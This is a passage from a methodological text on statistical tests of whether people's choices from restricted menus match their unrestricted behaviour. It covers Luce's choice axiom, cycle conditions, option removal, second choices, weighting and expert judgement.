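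In one of their examples, the menus are {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Suppose people choose b twice as often as a from {a, b, c}, b and d equally often from {b, d}, and a three times as often as d from {a, d}. Multiplying the ratios a/b, b/d and d/a gives 1/2 × 1 × 1/3, or 1/6. The product would be 1 if a single set of weights fit all three menus, so no such set exists.

Many of these equations are redundant. Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2025), in *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"*, show that when every option has a positive probability, the number that need checking is

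(sum of menu sizes) − (number of menus) − (number of options) + (number of groups),

where options belong to the same group if a series of overlapping menus connects them. For a chain of five pairs that runs through six actions, from a common one to a rare one, this gives 10 − 5 − 6 + 1 = 0. No answers to such a chain could ever contradict Luce's formula, so a tester who uses one to estimate a rare probability gets no warning of menu effects. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note the same problem in "star" designs, which compare one reference option with each of the others.

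The tester can create loops by adding pairs that skip a step. Four of these fit into the chain, which raises the number of equations to 18 − 9 − 6 + 1 = 4. If each step has odds of 10 to 1, a skipping pair has odds of 100 to 1, and the tester needs about 10,000 answers to estimate those odds within 10 percent. The tester can use the loops to detect some common faults. For example, someone who picks at random on one query in ten gives odds of about 6.6 to 1 at each step. These multiply to 43 to 1 over two steps, but the same person gives odds of only 16 to 1 on the skipping pair.

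Seshadri and Ugander suggest that experimenters who can collect only a few answers put all of them into one big loop of pairs, because their lower bound for this design does not grow with the number of options. If violations are widespread, most loops should contain some, but a loop without any is weak evidence about the menus outside it.

As with pairs alone, answers can close every loop and still not be conditional samples of unrestricted behavior. To check, the tester has to include unrestricted behavior as one of the menus. Each loop through that menu compares the odds between two options on a restricted menu with their odds in unrestricted behavior.

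### Comparing waiting with restricting

The most direct check is to pick a set S of actions that people often take, record which of these they take when unrestricted, and ask people to choose from S alone. The table shows how much data this requires for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.41 nats when S contains two equally common actions.

| Share of ordinary behavior in S | Restricted choices needed | Ordinary occasions to record |
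|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 370 | 750 |
| 1 in 10 | 370 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 370 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 370 | 3.7 million |

The tester should decide at random which occasions to restrict, so that hurried and unhurried days appear in both samples in roughly the same proportions. Comparing one half of the unrestricted record with the other also helps. If behavior drifted between the two halves, a similar difference between restricted and unrestricted choices is no evidence of a menu effect. For testers who can choose which options to withdraw, Scheid and colleagues show how to choose them to learn the most about a particular menu nobody has faced.

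Good agreement on common sets may not carry over to rare ones. Under random utility the gap can't exceed 1 − D(S), so a set that covers most of what people do will show only a small gap. Selection is also weaker for common sets. For the employee who deletes files, if hasty moments led to a deletion only twice as often as careful ones, the gap in backup rates would shrink from 57 percentage points to 6, which a tester might accept. Common sets also seldom contain anything shameful or dangerous, so testing them misses refusals and embarrassment.

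A tester can repeat the check on sets that cover a half, a tenth and a fiftieth of behavior. A gap that widens as the sets get rarer is a clear warning. If the gap stays the same, the tester still has to assume that this also holds for sets too rare to check.

Part of the check takes relatively little data even when the actions on a menu are rare. Suppose one in a thousand ordinary actions is in menu T, and people restricted to T pick an action in a smaller menu S, contained in T, a tenth of the time. The tester can compare the choices people make when restricted to S with the choices from T that fall in S. This takes about 3,700 answers from T instead of 3.7 million ordinary occasions. If the two disagree, restricted choices can't match ordinary behavior conditioned on the menu for both S and T. If they agree, the tester still needs to know whether choices from T match ordinary behavior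 conditioned on T.

### Waiting, or quietly removing options

Waiting for people's unrestricted choices to fall in S is the only method that yields conditional samples by definition, provided that behavior stays the same during the wait. Existing records can make this practical. If 1,000 employees each make ten relevant decisions a day, and one decision in 10,000 falls in S, a year of logs contains about 365 examples. These describe the workforce rather than any one employee, which is fine if the imitator is meant to behave like the workforce.

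Canonne and colleagues imagined another method, in which the environment restricts the options. A scientist growing yeast could add something to the dish that lets only cells with certain characteristics survive. Whether the survivors are a conditional sample depends on when they acquired those characteristics. If they already had them and the treatment only killed the other cells, the survivors are a sample from D_S. If the cells adapt to the treatment, they are more like people choosing from a restricted menu.

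With people, the closest equivalent is to remove an option without announcing it. Conlon and Mortimer (2010), in *Effects of Product Availability*, took top-selling products out of vending machines and recorded what customers bought instead. Because customers heard no instructions, had no reason to wonder what an experimenter wanted and spent their own money, this method removes the effects of wording, guesswork and hypothetical choice. It does not remove the effects of similar options or differences between people, because customers who wanted the missing snack still had to find a substitute.

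The measurements were noisy because sales rise and fall for many reasons. In their later paper on diversion ratios, Conlon and Mortimer compared each removal with ordinary periods chosen so that removing a product never raised total sales, and never cut them by more than that product's usual sales. They got precise estimates after also requiring that the shares of customers who switched to each alternative, or bought nothing, add up to 100 percent. These assumptions are reasonable for snacks, but assuming that removing a product never raises total sales rules out choice overload, so someone trying to measure menu effects could not make that assumption.

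Removing options can also change what people do afterwards. Irace (2018), in *Patient Loyalty in Hospital Choice*, studied New York patients who had to try a new hospital because of an emergency or a temporary closure after Hurricane Sandy. Patients were more likely to choose a hospital again because they had used it, separately from any lasting preference for it. A tester should therefore record unrestricted behavior before the restriction begins, or record it in different people.

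The main drawback is that a tester can usually remove only a few options from an environment without raising suspicion. A shop can run out of one snack without anyone suspecting an experiment. But to limit someone to two rude replies, a tester would have to make every polite reply unavailable, and anyone would notice that.

### Striking out the first choice

A tester can let people choose freely, strike out what they chose, and ask again until the answer falls in S. To save time, the tester can strike out a whole family of answers at once, such as all polite replies. If a person's ranking of the options stays the same throughout, their first answer in S is the one they would have given to a restricted question. The method therefore produces R_S rather than D_S, but it also records each person's unrestricted choice.

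That extra information lets us test the axiom without waiting for rare events. In *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020) derive the axiom from an assumption called independence from the past. Roughly, if a person ranks some options above all the others, knowing the order within the top group doesn't help predict the order within the rest. They also assume that people choose the option they rank highest from any menu. Under these assumptions, if a person's first choice is outside S, knowing what it is doesn't help predict which option they would choose from S.

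Suppose only two replies to an annoying email remain on the menu, a sarcastic one and an insulting one. Sarcasm is chosen by 90 percent of the people whose first choice was a polite answer, but by only half of those whose first choice was complaining to a manager. This difference contradicts the axiom, and the tester can detect it without observing any unprompted rude replies. Equal rates would have been less informative, because the few people who do send rude replies unprompted might still differ from everyone else.

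Second choices do not capture every menu effect, because people have already seen the option the tester removes. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose a book and then chose again without it. It compares models with these answers using the same equation that applied to car buyers' second choices. Suppose 20 percent of people choose book A, 10 percent choose book B, and a quarter of those who chose A pick B as their second choice. Then 15 percent of people who never see A should choose B. If only 9 percent do, A was probably making B look better, as a decoy or a more extreme option would, and a tester with only the second choices would miss this effect.

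### Weighting people's answers

A tester could use the formulas for selection to correct the gap, by collecting restricted choices from many people and weighting each person's answers by how often that person enters S when unrestricted. Suppose an office has 90 employees who are always careful and 10 who are always hasty, with the same habits as the careful and hasty moments in the earlier example. If everyone answers ten questions, 83 percent of the answers include a backup. The hasty employees enter S 100 times as often as the careful ones, so their answers each get 100 times the weight. This lowers the share to 26 percent, which matches the record. The correction assumes that each person's own choices satisfy the axiom. It would not help with one employee who is careful on some days and hasty on others, unless the tester weighted each answer by how often the employee enters S in that day's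 mood.

Weighting reduces precision because the hasty employees' answers now get nearly all the weight. The 1,000 weighted answers are only about as informative as 120 unweighted ones, so the tester would do better to ask the ten hasty employees more questions.

Finding the weights is harder. A tester who counts how often each employee deletes files will also see whether the employee made backups, and so will already be collecting conditional samples. Weighting saves effort only if the tester can get the weights with less work, such as by asking employees how often they delete files.

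The psychologist Rimma Teper reports a general consensus in the field that people aren't very good at predicting their own emotions and behavior. An article in the magazine The Psychologist describes studies in which people say how likely they and their peers are to donate to charity, cooperate or vote, and similar people then face the real situation. People consistently expect to behave much better than their peers. In one such study, by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), 83 percent of students expected to buy a flower in a charity sale and 43 percent did, an error of 1.9 nats in log-odds. People can also err in the other direction. Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould (2011) found that students cheated less on a math test than a similar group had predicted of themselves.

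Such errors distort the weighted result only if they change the ratios between people's weights. If everyone understated their deletions by a factor of five, the weighted answer would still be right. But hasty people may well be the least likely to notice how often they act in haste. If only the hasty employees understated their deletions, by a factor of ten, the estimated backup rate would be 53 percent instead of 26.

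### Asking someone to judge the odds

Instead of choosing, a person could act as the expert whom Canonne and colleagues proposed for answering pair queries. For example, an office manager could estimate how often employees delete files without a backup compared with how often they make one first. Because the expert estimates D directly, similar options, decoys and the lack of an opt-out don't distort the answer the way they distort a choice. The method also doesn't require anyone to delete a file or insult a colleague.

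The method assumes that the expert knows the odds and can express them. An expert who says only which action is likelier is just ranking the actions, so if the true split is 60:40, an imitator with a 95:5 split would still agree with the expert. Asking for a ratio gives the tester more information, but each answer will reflect any bias the expert has, and asking the same expert again won't reduce that bias.

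People may predict others' behavior more accurately than their own. In Epley and Dunning's study, students expected 56 percent of their peers to buy a flower, and 43 percent did. That is an error of 0.5 nats, compared with 1.9 nats when students predicted their own behavior, but it is still slightly larger than a typical decoy effect. Buying a flower is also a common, public act, and the students may have had a better idea of how often people do that than of how often they do something rare in private. A tester can measure an expert's accuracy on common pairs of actions and use it to correct later answers, but this assumes that the expert makes the same kind of error about rare ones.

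### Starting partway through a task

When a behavior happens in steps, a tester can carry out the first steps and ask a person to continue. For example, the tester could give the person the first half of an email, or a computer with the window for deleting files already open. The person is then free to choose the next step without a list of options.

Selection is a problem here too, because people who reach a step by themselves tend to have the moods, plans or knowledge that lead there, and people whom the tester places there may not. The two groups will continue in the same way if these hidden factors are unrelated to the earlier steps, or if they don't affect what people do next once those steps are known. Copying an address from a document into a form nearly meets the second condition, since everything that matters is on the page. Taking over a stranger's chess game doesn't meet it, because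 the first player may have been preparing an attack that the second doesn't see from the board.

Testers can restore some of the missing context by showing the person the message that started the argument, or by handing back the person's own unfinished draft a day later. The draft brings back much of what the person knew, though probably not the anger. There seems to be little direct evidence on how closely people's continuations match what they would have written at the time. A tester could collect some by interrupting people halfway through ordinary tasks and comparing what they write when they return with what uninterrupted people write.

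A safer version is to let people reach an intermediate step on their own and only then restrict their choices. Suppose the employee starts to tidy a shared folder with probability 0.01 at careful moments and 0.2 at hasty ones. Once tidying, the employee deletes a file with probability 0.1 if careful and 0.5 if hasty, which gives the same overall deletion rates as before. If a tester waits for the tidying to start and then asks how the employee would delete a file, the answer includes a backup 42 percent of the time. That is much closer to the 26 percent in the record than the 83 percent from asking at random moments is. The tester waits about 34 occasions for each answer, compared with 92 for an actual deletion.
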